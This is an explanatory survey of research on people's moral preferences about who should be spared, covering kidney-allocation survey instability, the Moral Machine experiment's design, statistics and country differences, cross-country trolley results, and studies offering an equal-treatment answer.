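Here A_F and B_F are the values of the fact for the two patients, such as 10 and 15 years of life gained. If the sum is far from zero, the person thinks one patient has a much stronger claim. If it is close to zero, the person thinks the claims are almost equal, and people changed their answers most in these cases. Boerstler and colleagues had found the same pattern and pointed out that the most informative answers are therefore the least reliable. A researcher who wants to know exactly how someone weighs a child's need for a parent against five more years of life has to ask about close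 cases, because answers to easy ones reveal little about the weights.

People may also change how they decide, not just what they decide in a particular case. Keswani and colleagues call this "model instability". They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often two of these models would pick the same patient, correcting for agreement by chance. For instance, if two models agreed on 80 per cent of pairs and chance would produce 50 per cent, the score would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

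In the earlier study, Boerstler and colleagues found that models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 73 per cent. On this measure, people were only a little more similar to their past selves than to strangers. But part of the disagreement comes from the method, because models still agreed on only about 89 per cent of pairs when the researchers generated the choices from a fixed rule.

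This instability also affects machines that learn from people's answers. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both kinds of instability and trained software to predict each person's choices. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse over time.

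Keswani and colleagues consider whether a machine should follow a person's latest answer, an earlier one, some combination of them, or none at all when the answers change. They think it depends on why the person changed. For example, a participant might count past drinking against a patient in the first session but ignore it in the last. She may have concluded that a hospital should not punish people for drinking, which would make the later answer the better guide, or she may have grown tired and stopped reading that line, which would make the earlier answer better. Her choices would look the same in both cases. Many participants did rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, and the researchers could not tell whether this was fatigue or a more settled view.

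A third possibility is that she considers the two patients equally deserving and picks one at random. Boerstler and colleagues observe that her view would then be stable even though her answers were not. The patients would still care who was chosen, so a hospital would still need some way to choose between them.

Better surveys could help here. Researchers can repeat their questions, let people say they have no preference, and ask for reasons as well as choices. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session is good enough where people have clear preferences or where 80 to 90 per cent stability will do, but not for policies as important as who receives a kidney. Repeated sessions demand a lot of participants, though, and only 132 of the 1,410 people in the larger study gave valid answers in all five.

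Both studies asked people with no stake in the outcome about hypothetical cases, and those cases involved kidneys rather than cars. But moral judgements can be unstable in other dilemmas too. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research on trolley-style dilemmas in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their judgement about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

Asking people for their reasons would help researchers tell fatigue from reflection, but some people may not have a settled view to report. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing these people more cases and following the preferences they eventually form. The researchers would then be recording a view that their own questions had helped create.

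## How did the Moral Machine put the question?

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose between crashes without having to define a value or give a reason, and the researchers worked out afterwards how much each feature of a crash had affected their choices. Awad and colleagues had ruled out an ordinary survey because it could not cover so many possible crashes in so many countries. Twelve features with two values each make 4,096 combinations, and the total is much larger when each group can contain several characters of different kinds. Recruiting a representative sample in each of some 200 countries would be extremely difficult, and running a nine-factor experiment on each sample would "verge on impossible". So the researchers built what they call a serious game and hoped it would go viral.

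### A session of thirteen dilemmas

A visitor sees two pictures under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The car's brakes have failed. One picture shows the result of staying on course and the other the result of swerving, with skulls marking the characters who will die. A button opens a written description, which helps visitors tell apart characters such as the doctor and the executive. The visitor picks an outcome, a short animation plays, and the next dilemma appears. A session has 13 dilemmas in shuffled order.

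For each group, the site draws one to five characters from a set of 20: a man, a woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog, a cat, and male and female versions of an elderly person, a large person, an athlete, an executive and a doctor. One dilemma in each session can put any of these characters on either side in any numbers. The other 12 dilemmas test six dimensions, with two for each. Awad and colleagues count the possible line-ups for each dimension in their supplementary material.

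| Dimension | The two groups | Possible line-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans and the same number of pets | 193,038 |
| Social status | Higher-status and lower-status characters, in equal numbers | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female characters and their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | Younger characters and older ones of the same sex, in equal numbers | 461 |
| Fitness | Fitter characters and less fit ones of the same sex, in equal numbers | 461 |
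| Number | A group and the same group with one to four extra characters | 1,168,629 |

The dilemmas about age use six pairings of a younger character with an older one of the same sex: boy with man, boy with elderly man, man with elderly man, and the three female equivalents. The site picks one to five pairs, possibly with repeats, and puts the younger member of each pair on one side and the older member on the other. This gives 6 + 21 + 56 + 126 + 252 = 461 line-ups, including the brake-failure case described earlier. "Young" in the results therefore means "younger", since a middle-aged man counts as young when he is paired with an elderly man.

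The site then chooses three more attributes at random. The first is which group will die if the car does nothing (two possibilities). The second is whether both groups are pedestrians or one is in the car, and if so which (three). The third is whether pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or without a signal (three). Multiplying the 1,421,927 line-ups by 2 × 3 × 3 gives 25,594,686 dilemmas.

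More than four fifths of these dilemmas concern number, but visitors saw the six dimensions equally often. Age and number therefore each received about six million answers. The answers about age had only 8,298 versions of the dilemma to cover, while those about number had 21 million, most of which nobody ever saw.

At the end of a session, visitors could see which characters they had spared and sacrificed most, compare their priorities with other people's, and share the result with friends. They could then start again. The published analysis uses answers that 2.3 million people gave between 23 June 2016 and 20 December 2017.

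### Separating one reason from another

The team used conjoint analysis to separate the possible reasons behind a choice. Market researchers have used this method since the 1970s to find out what customers value in a product. Respondents choose between options that differ in several attributes, which the researcher varies independently.

Suppose a survey asks only whether to spare three children or one pensioner, and 90 per cent of respondents spare the children. Nobody can tell whether they cared about age or numbers. A conjoint survey would instead choose the size of each group at random, so that the following four cases come up equally often.

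| Children | Pensioners | Respondents who spare the children | Respondents who spare the pensioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 50% |

On average, respondents spare the children 70 per cent of the time and the pensioners 30 per cent. The difference of 0.40 is due to age, because the children were the larger group no more often than the pensioners were. The same answers give the effect of group size. Respondents spare groups of three in 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent of cases, an average of 60 per cent. They spare groups of one in 40 per cent of cases on average, so the difference is 0.20.

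The Moral Machine separates age from number more simply, by keeping the two groups the same size whenever it tests age. It separates age from the other three attributes by randomisation. The younger group is in the car's path as often as the older one and is no more likely to be crossing on red, so a dislike of swerving or of jaywalkers cancels out over many answers.

Because the groups are kept equal in size, only the random dilemma in each session can help show how many pensioners it would take to outweigh one child. A programmer who wanted to follow public opinion would need to know that.

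### The average marginal component effect

The political scientists Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, defined the quantity that the invented survey measures. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of an attribute is the change in the probability that people choose an option when that attribute changes, averaged over everything else that varies. For age in the Moral Machine, it is

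AMCE = Σ_c p(c) × [P(spare the group | younger, c) − P(spare the group | older, c)]

Here c is one combination of the other circumstances, for example that the group is crossing on red and will die unless the car swerves. The term in brackets is the difference age makes in those circumstances, and p(c) is that combination's weight in the average.

Awad and colleagues found an AMCE of 0.49 for age, which means that the probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the older group. The visitor has to spare exactly one of the two groups in every age dilemma, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Visitors therefore spared the younger group in about 74.5 per cent of these dilemmas and the older group in about 25.5 per cent.

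These are percentages of decisions, not of people. The AMCE would be the same whether three quarters of visitors spared the younger group every time and the rest never did, or every visitor spared it in three dilemmas out of four.

The size of an effect also depends on which groups the researchers pair. Late in the project, the team added a few dilemmas that pair groups of the same kind, such as women against women, but left them out of the main results. Age cannot affect a choice between two equally young groups. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects for every dimension except number, where a larger group can only face a smaller one. The figure for age would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

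An average can also hide differences between cases. Visitors might favour the young strongly among pedestrians but only weakly among passengers. The team calculated separate AMCEs for some cases of this kind, but there are far too many to check them all by hand. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) counts more than 11,000 possible interactions between three features. But nine averages are easy to compare between countries, or between people and language models, as *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

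The AMCE also weakens one of the arguments for such a large experiment, because estimating an average does not require an answer for every combination of attributes. Hainmueller and colleagues tested eight attributes of imaginary presidential candidates, which allowed nearly 187,000 different candidates, with only 311 respondents who each judged six pairs. The Moral Machine needed millions of respondents mainly to compare countries and to study finer detail, and even in comparing countries, the team included any country with at least 100 respondents.

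### Calculating and checking the averages

To estimate an AMCE, the researchers turn each dilemma into two records, one for each group, and enter 1 if the visitor spared the group and 0 if not. If every attribute varied freely, they could subtract the average for older groups from the average for younger ones. But *ConjointNet* (2025) objects that the Moral Machine lacked the fully randomised design that conjoint analysis requires.

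The team had ruled out combinations that made no sense, such as passengers crossing on red. If visitors are harder on jaywalkers, comparing all pedestrians with all passengers would make visitors seem less willing to protect pedestrians than they are. Awad and colleagues therefore measured the preference for pedestrians only in dilemmas without signals, and the effect of legality only where both groups were on foot. Within each subset, the remaining attributes still varied at random, so the comparison is fair. This answers the objection for the averages, though each average applies only to the kind of dilemma it came from.

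The site also showed dilemmas without signals more often than the others. To stop them from dominating the averages, the researchers gave more weight to answers from the less common kinds of dilemma. They then used an ordinary linear regression to estimate the AMCE. The method makes no assumption about how people decide, so it applies whether visitors weighed all nine factors or followed a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on.

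This approach assumes that a visitor's answer depends neither on the dilemmas that came before nor on the position of the two pictures. Both were random, so the researchers could check this by calculating the AMCEs separately for each of the thirteen dilemmas in a session and for each position on the screen. The estimates were very similar, and none changed direction. The dilemmas that visitors saw also closely matched the intended mix.

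These checks all concern averages over many people. They would not detect visitors who changed their answers from one week to the next, as participants in the kidney studies did, because the site was very unlikely to show anyone the same dilemma twice.

Some visitors may have misread the pictures. Those who opened the written descriptions showed larger effects, so the published figures may be slightly too small. Results from phones and computers differed a little, but never in direction.

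### What the dilemmas leave out

In every dilemma, visitors had to choose between two outcomes. They could not ask the car to treat both groups equally, or to slow down and stop. Awad and colleagues left out the safe option so that nobody could avoid the hard decision. They argue that realistic crashes involve so many factors that answers about one crash would apply to little else.

The outcomes are certain, and in the main part of the site they are always deaths rather than injuries. There is also no doubt about who the car will hit. A real car might mistake a short adult for a child, and someone who would spare a child may not want a car to act on a 60 per cent chance that a pedestrian is one. We cannot learn from the Moral Machine whether people would want this, because its characters are always what they appear to be.

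All the characters are strangers to the visitor. The team defends this by noting that its earlier work found no strong effect of imagining relatives in the car. But imagining a relative did make the sacrifice seem less moral in one of those studies, so this defense is only partly reassuring. In the manuscript of the *Nature* paper, Awad and colleagues add that the earlier work had reached only Americans. They also expect that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed people whose names and faces the public knows, and present their data as a baseline for measuring that change.

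### Two million volunteers

Visitors had heard about the site and chose to use it, so they were not a random sample. Awad and colleagues report that 27 per cent of those who gave their details were women, and that most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

A huge sample almost eliminates random sampling error. A sample of a few hundred people may happen to include unusually many who favour the young, but such chance differences even out as the sample grows. The standard error of the age result, a measure of this sampling error, is only 0.0008. For a country with 100 visitors who each completed one session, it would be roughly 0.06. Neither figure accounts for selection bias, which arises when people who take part differ from those who don't. If the site attracts people who are unusually keen on saving the young, recruiting another million visitors in the same way will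 not correct that bias.

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares sampling to tasting soup. One spoonful is enough for a pot of any size, as long as the cook has stirred it. He shows that the error in an average is always the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √[(1 − f) / f] × σ

In this formula, f is the fraction of the population that answers, σ is the standard deviation of opinions in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether they answer. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose for themselves whether to answer.

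Meng applies this to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, in which he estimates a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. Even with a ρ this small, if 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, answered such a survey, the error would be about 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A truly random sample of 400 people would be about as accurate.

The Moral Machine also had 2.3 million visitors, but they are a much smaller fraction of the people whose values are at stake. With the same ρ and a population of five billion adults, the estimated share of people who would spare the younger group could be wrong by about ten percentage points. The real ρ is unknown and may differ between the nine attributes. An error of ten points would still leave a clear majority of choices favouring the young, but it could reverse a weak preference.

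*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* gives a real example of this by comparing two surveys of how many Indian adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. The larger one typically had 25,000 respondents but did not sample them randomly, and its average error was 37 per cent. The smaller one, a designed survey of about 2,700 people, had an average error of 14 per cent.

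Awad and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn policymakers not to treat their data as the final word. Their first defence is that their visitors resemble the internet users who are interested in self-driving cars and likely to adopt them early. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict whether the first buyers will accept the cars, but much weaker if the aim is to find society's values, which include those of people who will never buy one.

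They also point out that the differences between countries match cultural groupings that other researchers had already found. Random clicking would not produce such a pattern, so the answers contain some information. But if the site attracted the same kind of unrepresentative person everywhere, the pattern could still appear even though every country's average was wrong.

The most direct reply is a test on American visitors who had completed the questionnaire. Awad and colleagues divided them into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, then weighted the answers in each cell to match its share of the population in census data. If young male graduates with high incomes made up 10 per cent of visitors but 5 per cent of Americans, for example, each of their answers would count half as much. Twenty cells had no visitors, but they covered less than 4 per cent of the population. Reweighting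 made little difference to any result except the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was already weak.

This makes it unlikely that the surplus of young men explains the main American results. But the test assumes that a 60-year-old woman who seeks out a website about car crashes thinks like women of the same age, income and education who don't visit it, which the team calls a strong assumption. The team did not repeat the test for the other 129 countries in its comparison.

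The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France supplied a large share of the visitors, so the team had to choose how to weight countries in the worldwide averages. Equal weights would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting by population would let the largest few countries dominate. The team applied no weights, and described all three options as justifiable and open to criticism.

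## What did people answer, and how far do countries differ?

Visitors to the Moral Machine most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious visitors all leaned the same way on average. Countries differed more than these groups did, but mostly in the strength of their preferences rather than the direction.

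### Nine preferences

Awad and colleagues show most of the worldwide effects only as bars on a chart. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) give figures for all nine in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. Each effect is an AMCE, the difference between the probabilities of sparing the two kinds of group, so it can also be used to calculate how often visitors spared the favoured group.

| Visitors favoured | Over | Effect | Share of decisions |
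|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger characters | Older characters | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Pedestrians crossing legally | Pedestrians crossing illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher-status characters | Lower-status characters | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fitter characters | Less fit characters | 0.16 | 58% |
| Female characters | Male characters | 0.12 | 56% |
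| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course | Swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

These figures are shares of decisions, not of people, so the 21 per cent for pets doesn't mean that a fifth of visitors value a dog above a person. Some visitors may have followed a rule that ignored species, such as always staying on course. But the preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine, so either few visitors followed that rule or nearly as many always swerved.

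The effect for number, 0.51, is an average over groups with one to four extra characters. The preference grew with the number of extra characters, and the average is about the same as the effect of two. For "higher status", the main analysis was designed to compare only executives with homeless people. Awad and colleagues left out doctors, pregnant women and criminals to make the result easier to interpret, though including them made little difference.

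Philosophers who write about the trolley problem care a great deal whether someone causes a death or merely lets it happen. Visitors to the Moral Machine gave this distinction little weight when a car was in control, and chose to keep the car on course in only 53 per cent of decisions. They were almost as evenly divided between sparing pedestrians and sparing passengers. In the manuscript of their paper, Awad and colleagues say both preferences seem too weak to be fully relevant to policy. They call the three strongest preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics, but one of these is for sparing the young, and German guidelines had already rejected distinctions by age in 2017.

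The order of the nine effects depends partly on the design of the experiment. The main results leave out the late dilemmas between groups of the same kind, and including them would more than halve effects such as those of age and species. Visitors who see two similar groups can base their choice on little except the signals, the car's course and whether the victims are passengers, so Awad and colleagues expect those three effects to become stronger. The preference for law-abiding pedestrians would then rise above 0.35 and overtake the preferences for humans (about 0.29) and for the young.

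A separate survey found some of the same main preferences. Paulo and colleagues report that the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray asked people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. Among participants given only two answers to choose from, 96.1 per cent would save children rather than elderly people, and 99.6 per cent would save more lives rather than fewer. These majorities are much larger than the Moral Machine's, perhaps because the survey asked how to program cars in general, without the signals and swerving that complicated each case on the website.

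### From babies to cats

The team ranked individual characters using the one fully random dilemma in each session. In about a million decisions where a character stood alone on one side, they compared how often visitors spared that character with how often they spared a lone adult man or woman. The order, from most to least spared, was: baby in a stroller, girl, boy, pregnant woman, male doctor, female doctor, female athlete, female executive, male athlete, male executive, large woman, large man, homeless person, elderly man, elderly woman, dog, criminal and cat.

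The probability of sparing a lone girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing a lone adult, and for a lone cat it was 0.16 lower. These differences are small compared with the effect of 0.58 for species. A likely reason is that the lone character often faced a group of up to five, and visitors tended to save the larger group regardless of who the lone character was.

The criminal ranks below the dog because visitors spared a lone criminal less often than a lone dog when each faced a similar mix of opponents. The ranking does not measure how many visitors would save the dog if they had to choose between a dog and a criminal. The preference for female characters was not uniform, since the male doctor and the elderly man ranked just above the female doctor and the elderly woman.

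### Differences between individuals

After a session, visitors could report their age, gender, education, income, and political and religious views. Awad and colleagues used the answers of 492,921 people to see whether these characteristics affected their preferences. They included all six in one regression because the characteristics are correlated. For instance, women on the site were more likely to be young, so simply comparing women with men would partly compare younger visitors with older ones.

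All the effects in this analysis were below 0.1. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, by 0.06. Awad and colleagues also report in the manuscript that visitors who were one standard deviation more religious were more inclined to spare humans (0.09) and pedestrians (0.06), and less inclined to spare the lawful (0.08) and the fit (0.06).

The published paper prints some of these figures with a per cent sign, but in a regression on a yes-or-no choice, 0.06 normally means six percentage points. If it does here, the difference between men's and women's answers was not trivial. When the probability of sparing the female characters falls by six points, the probability of sparing the male ones rises by six, so the AMCE changes by 0.12, which is as large as the worldwide preference for female characters.

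The team also compared pairs of contrasting groups of visitors, such as people earning less than $10,000 a year and people earning more than $80,000, or the most religious quarter and the least religious quarter. All twelve groups leaned in the same direction on all nine preferences. For example, men and women both favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly.

Groups can share an overall preference even when their members disagree a lot. Visitors favoured female characters overall, yet spared the male ones in 44 per cent of decisions. Awad and colleagues conclude that individual differences matter for theory but are not essential information for policymakers. This is reasonable if a regulator only wants to know which way opinion leans. A regulator who had to weigh one preference against another would also need to know how strong each one is and whose preferences to use.

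### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues identified visitors' countries from their internet addresses. They calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. The smallest sample had 101 people and the largest 448,125.

To compare the countries, the team converted each effect into a standardised score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the effect in one country, μ is the average across all 130, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries' effects are spread. If the average effect for age were 0.48 and the standard deviation 0.06, a country with an effect of 0.36 would score −2. Respondents there would still have spared the younger group in 68 per cent of decisions, but their preference would be unusually weak compared with other countries.

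Nine such scores describe each country, and the distance between countries A and B is

d(A, B) = √[Σ_k (z_A,k − z_B,k)²]

where k runs over the nine preferences. The team used these distances in a hierarchical clustering, which begins by treating every country as a cluster of its own. At each step, the computer merges the two clusters whose combination adds least to the variation within clusters. It continues until all the countries belong to one cluster, and the sequence of mergers forms a tree. The team found three main branches.

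The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox traditions. Within it, the Scandinavian countries and the Commonwealth countries form separate subgroups. Visitors from this cluster preferred staying on course more strongly than visitors from elsewhere did.

The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan and other countries with a Confucian tradition, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Respondents from these countries showed a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of higher status.

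The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories that France governs or once governed. Respondents there favoured the young, people of higher status, women and the fit more strongly than other respondents did, but their preference for humans over pets was much weaker. All three clusters had similar preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people who crossed legally.

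The cluster names are only approximate. When Awad and colleagues divided the same tree into nine smaller clusters, Vietnam and Tunisia shared a cluster with Britain and the United States. Brazil was with Poland, Russia and Kazakhstan, and the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were with France.

The team compared these nine clusters with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists drew from international surveys of values. If each cluster is named after the cultural group most common in it, 59 per cent of the countries are in a cluster named after their own group. The figure falls to 54 per cent if each name can be used only once. A thousand random divisions of the countries matched the map much less well, so chance alone does not explain the overlap.

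Language does not seem to explain the clusters either. Much the same clusters appeared among visitors who had looked only at the pictures, and Spain was in the Western cluster rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America.

There is less evidence that the countries fall naturally into three clusters. This kind of clustering always produces a tree, even from data with no real groups. The team compared its method with alternatives on two statistical measures. With few clusters, a different method did better on each measure, although the team's method did well on one of them when it divided the countries into more clusters.

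Standardising the scores also gives all nine preferences equal influence on the result. The effect for staying on course ranged only from about 0 to 0.1 across countries, while the effect for sparing humans ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, but a gap of one standard deviation counts equally for both. Two countries can therefore end up far apart because of a preference that is weak in both.

### What a score of zero means

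The project's website presents the country results on another scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to misread. Japanese visitors clearly preferred to save the larger group, but Japan's score for sparing more people is 0.00, which makes it look as if they did not care how many people died.

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, use these scores to test language models that might control robots, and they explain how the scale works. The website ranks 117 countries and calculates

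score = (country's effect − lowest effect) / (highest effect − lowest effect)

The country with the weakest preference always scores 0 and the one with the strongest always scores 1. This would be true even if all 117 effects were between 0.50 and 0.51.

Japan had the weakest preference for sparing more people of the 130 countries in the data. Its effect was 0.374, which means Japanese visitors saved the larger group in about 69 per cent of decisions, compared with 75.5 per cent worldwide. Even the most extreme country on this preference is less than seven percentage points from the worldwide figure.

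| Score on the 0-to-1 scale | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Ng and Kasneci found that the underlying effects for these three preferences were positive in all 130 countries. Visitors from China, which scored 0.10, therefore still favoured the young, but less than visitors from most other countries did. According to the formula, a score of 0.50 is the midpoint between the weakest and strongest countries, not a sign of indifference. Ng and Kasneci call it the median, which can differ from the midpoint. Standardised scores can be misread in the same way, since a negative score means only that a preference is weaker than average.

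The scale is also sensitive to unusual results from small places. When Ng and Kasneci recalculated the scores from the public data, they could reproduce the website's figures for age only by leaving out Guernsey and Réunion. Respondents in these two small territories have the strongest preferences for the young among the 130 countries and territories, with effects of 0.64 and 0.60. Including them changes the age scores of the four countries in the table by up to 0.12, although the answers from those four countries stay the same. Small samples often produce extreme results by chance, and the sampling error for the smallest countries is large compared with most of the differences between countries.

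### Culture, wealth and institutions

Awad and colleagues also tested whether differences in countries' answers followed known differences in their culture and institutions. They used a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two measures put the countries in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Characteristic of the country | Moral Machine result | ρ | Countries |
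|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more people | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing the lawful | 0.30 | 122 |
| National income per person | Sparing the lawful | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | Sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Difference from US preferences | 0.49 | 72 |

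Individualism measures how far a culture emphasises individuals rather than the groups they belong to. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in individualistic countries care more about how many people are saved because they value each person separately, while people in collectivistic countries have more respect for their elders. They think visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers because they are used to seeing people break rules without punishment. When a country's rule of law was one standard deviation stronger, the preference for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally was 3.4 percentage points higher.

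The measure of women's health combines life expectancy with the ratio of girls to boys at birth, which is low where parents abort female foetuses or kill baby girls. Visitors in nearly all countries favoured female characters, but the preference was stronger where women's prospects of survival were better. Countries that differed more from the United States in culture, according to the World Values Survey, also tended to differ more from it in their visitors' nine preferences (the last correlation in the table, 0.49).

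These correlations are moderate, and the team does not claim to have found their causes. Rich countries often have effective courts and individualistic cultures, so it is hard to tell which of these characteristics matters, if any. The two results for individualism are also partly the same result, because in the countries where visitors cared most about numbers, they also tended to care most about youth (a correlation of 0.65). The main relationships held when the team controlled for several other characteristics, but the team could not control for characteristics that nobody had measured.

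Explanations are also easy to think of afterwards. If collectivistic countries had shown the stronger preference for saving more people, one could have said that their citizens put the group before the individual.

Visitors from countries with greater income inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally, perhaps because inequality had come to seem normal to them. But Awad and colleagues point out that high-status people were probably overrepresented among the visitors, especially in unequal countries, and some of them may have been saving people like themselves. In that case, the correlation would reflect who visited the site more than what the country as a whole believes.

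Careless clicking is a less likely explanation for the differences between countries. It would weaken all nine of a country's preferences at once, but countries' preference for humans had almost no correlation with their preference for the young.

The team's supplementary results show why correlations of this kind do not establish causes. Genetic distance from the United States predicted differences in preferences better than cultural distance did, with a correlation of 0.58, and the relationship remained after the team controlled for geographical distance. Yet the measure uses only neutral genes, which do not influence behaviour. These genes change at random over time, so differences in them show roughly how long ago two populations separated. Awad and colleagues think that populations with more recent common ancestors have had less time to drift apart culturally and more easily adopt each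 other's norms. Shared history could also explain many of the other correlations.

### The same order in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also has a "Classic" mode with three traditional trolley cases, in which a man dressed in blue makes the decision instead of a car. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who completed all three cases between June 2017 and March 2019. It included only countries with at least 200 of these participants.

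In each case, a runaway vehicle is about to kill five railway workers, and a man can save them. In Switch, he can send it onto another track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, he can also divert it towards one worker, whose body will stop it from reaching the five. In Footbridge, he can push a large man in front of it.

All three scenarios put the same number of lives at stake but differ in how the one person dies. In Switch, his death is a side effect, as in Foot's original tram case. In Footbridge, his death is the means of saving the others, and the man in blue has to use physical force. Loop is in between, because it requires no force and people find it hard to say whether the worker's death is intended or only foreseen.

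On average across countries, 81 per cent of respondents accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Earlier studies had suggested the same order but were often too small to detect the difference between Switch and Loop. In a project covering 19 countries, for example, the difference was statistically significant in only 11.

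Awad and colleagues argue that a pattern this widespread probably comes from basic ways of thinking rather than from the norms of particular cultures. This is plausible, but none of the 42 countries is in Africa, and the team estimates that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. The sample may also help explain why as many as half accepted pushing the man, since other research has found that people born after 1990 are more likely to accept such sacrifices.

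The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries. Differences due to chance should shrink as samples grow, so the team used sample sizes to judge which differences were real. Among countries with larger samples, the gap in acceptance between Switch and Loop was similar, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge still varied, which suggests that culture strongly influences how people judge pushing someone to his death.

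Part of the variation was associated with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. In the 23 countries with data, acceptance of the sacrifice was higher where relational mobility was higher, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Other studies have found that people see those who endorse such sacrifices as less trustworthy. Awad and colleagues suggest that this reputation does more harm in societies where it is hard to replace lost friends.

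They admit that one could have predicted the opposite. Where people can change friends easily, they have to compete to be chosen, so they might take more care to seem trustworthy. The studies of trustworthiness also came only from Western countries with high relational mobility. Nobody had shown that the sacrifice damages a person's reputation in societies with low relational mobility, and the explanation depends on that.

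Studies that compared only the United States with China or Japan probably exaggerated the difference between East and West. Americans accepted the sacrifices much more often than Chinese or Japanese participants did, as earlier studies had found. But the United States is among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones. Acceptance also varied more within Asia than within the West.

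## Did forced choices hide a wish for equal treatment?

Every dilemma on the Moral Machine was a forced choice between two outcomes, so a visitor who thought cars should ignore the victims' ages had no way to say so. Researchers later offered a third answer, such as "treat them equally". Large majorities chose it when the question was about men and women, but the result depended heavily on the wording when the question was about children and elderly people.

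### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, distinguish two kinds of information a car might use. Personal features describe the potential victims, such as their age, gender or status. Structural features describe the situation, such as how many people are on each side and whether the car would have to swerve. The two psychologists suspected that the Moral Machine found preferences about personal features largely because it made visitors choose between people.

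The first study, in April 2019, had 2,352 participants from samples that roughly matched the US and British populations in age, gender and ethnicity. Separate questions covered eight features and left out pets. They concerned general policy rather than a particular crash, for example whether programmers should make self-driving cars kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. About half the participants could choose only between these two answers. The rest could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

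Of the participants who had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7 per cent saved women. Of those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did. These results are compatible because someone who sees no good reason to favour either sex must still pick one if forced to choose, and a slight inclination is enough to decide it. Her answer shows which way she leans, but not whether she wants cars to act on that inclination.

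Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions. The exception was the question about number, where most people still wanted the car to save the larger group.

Bigman and Gray make the same point using race, which the Moral Machine left out. If the site had forced visitors to choose between Black and white pedestrians, the combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want to share the road with racist cars. The psychologists accept that people often discriminate in practice, but point out that many of them say they believe in equality. They also think equal treatment would be fairly easy to program, since a car can ignore a pedestrian's age and gender or be built without the means to detect them.

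The third answer in this study had an advantage because it was the only one that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore changed it in a second study, with 843 Americans. The new answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most participants still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). However, 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. This exception makes sense if people think someone can be held responsible for jaywalking but not for being old or male.

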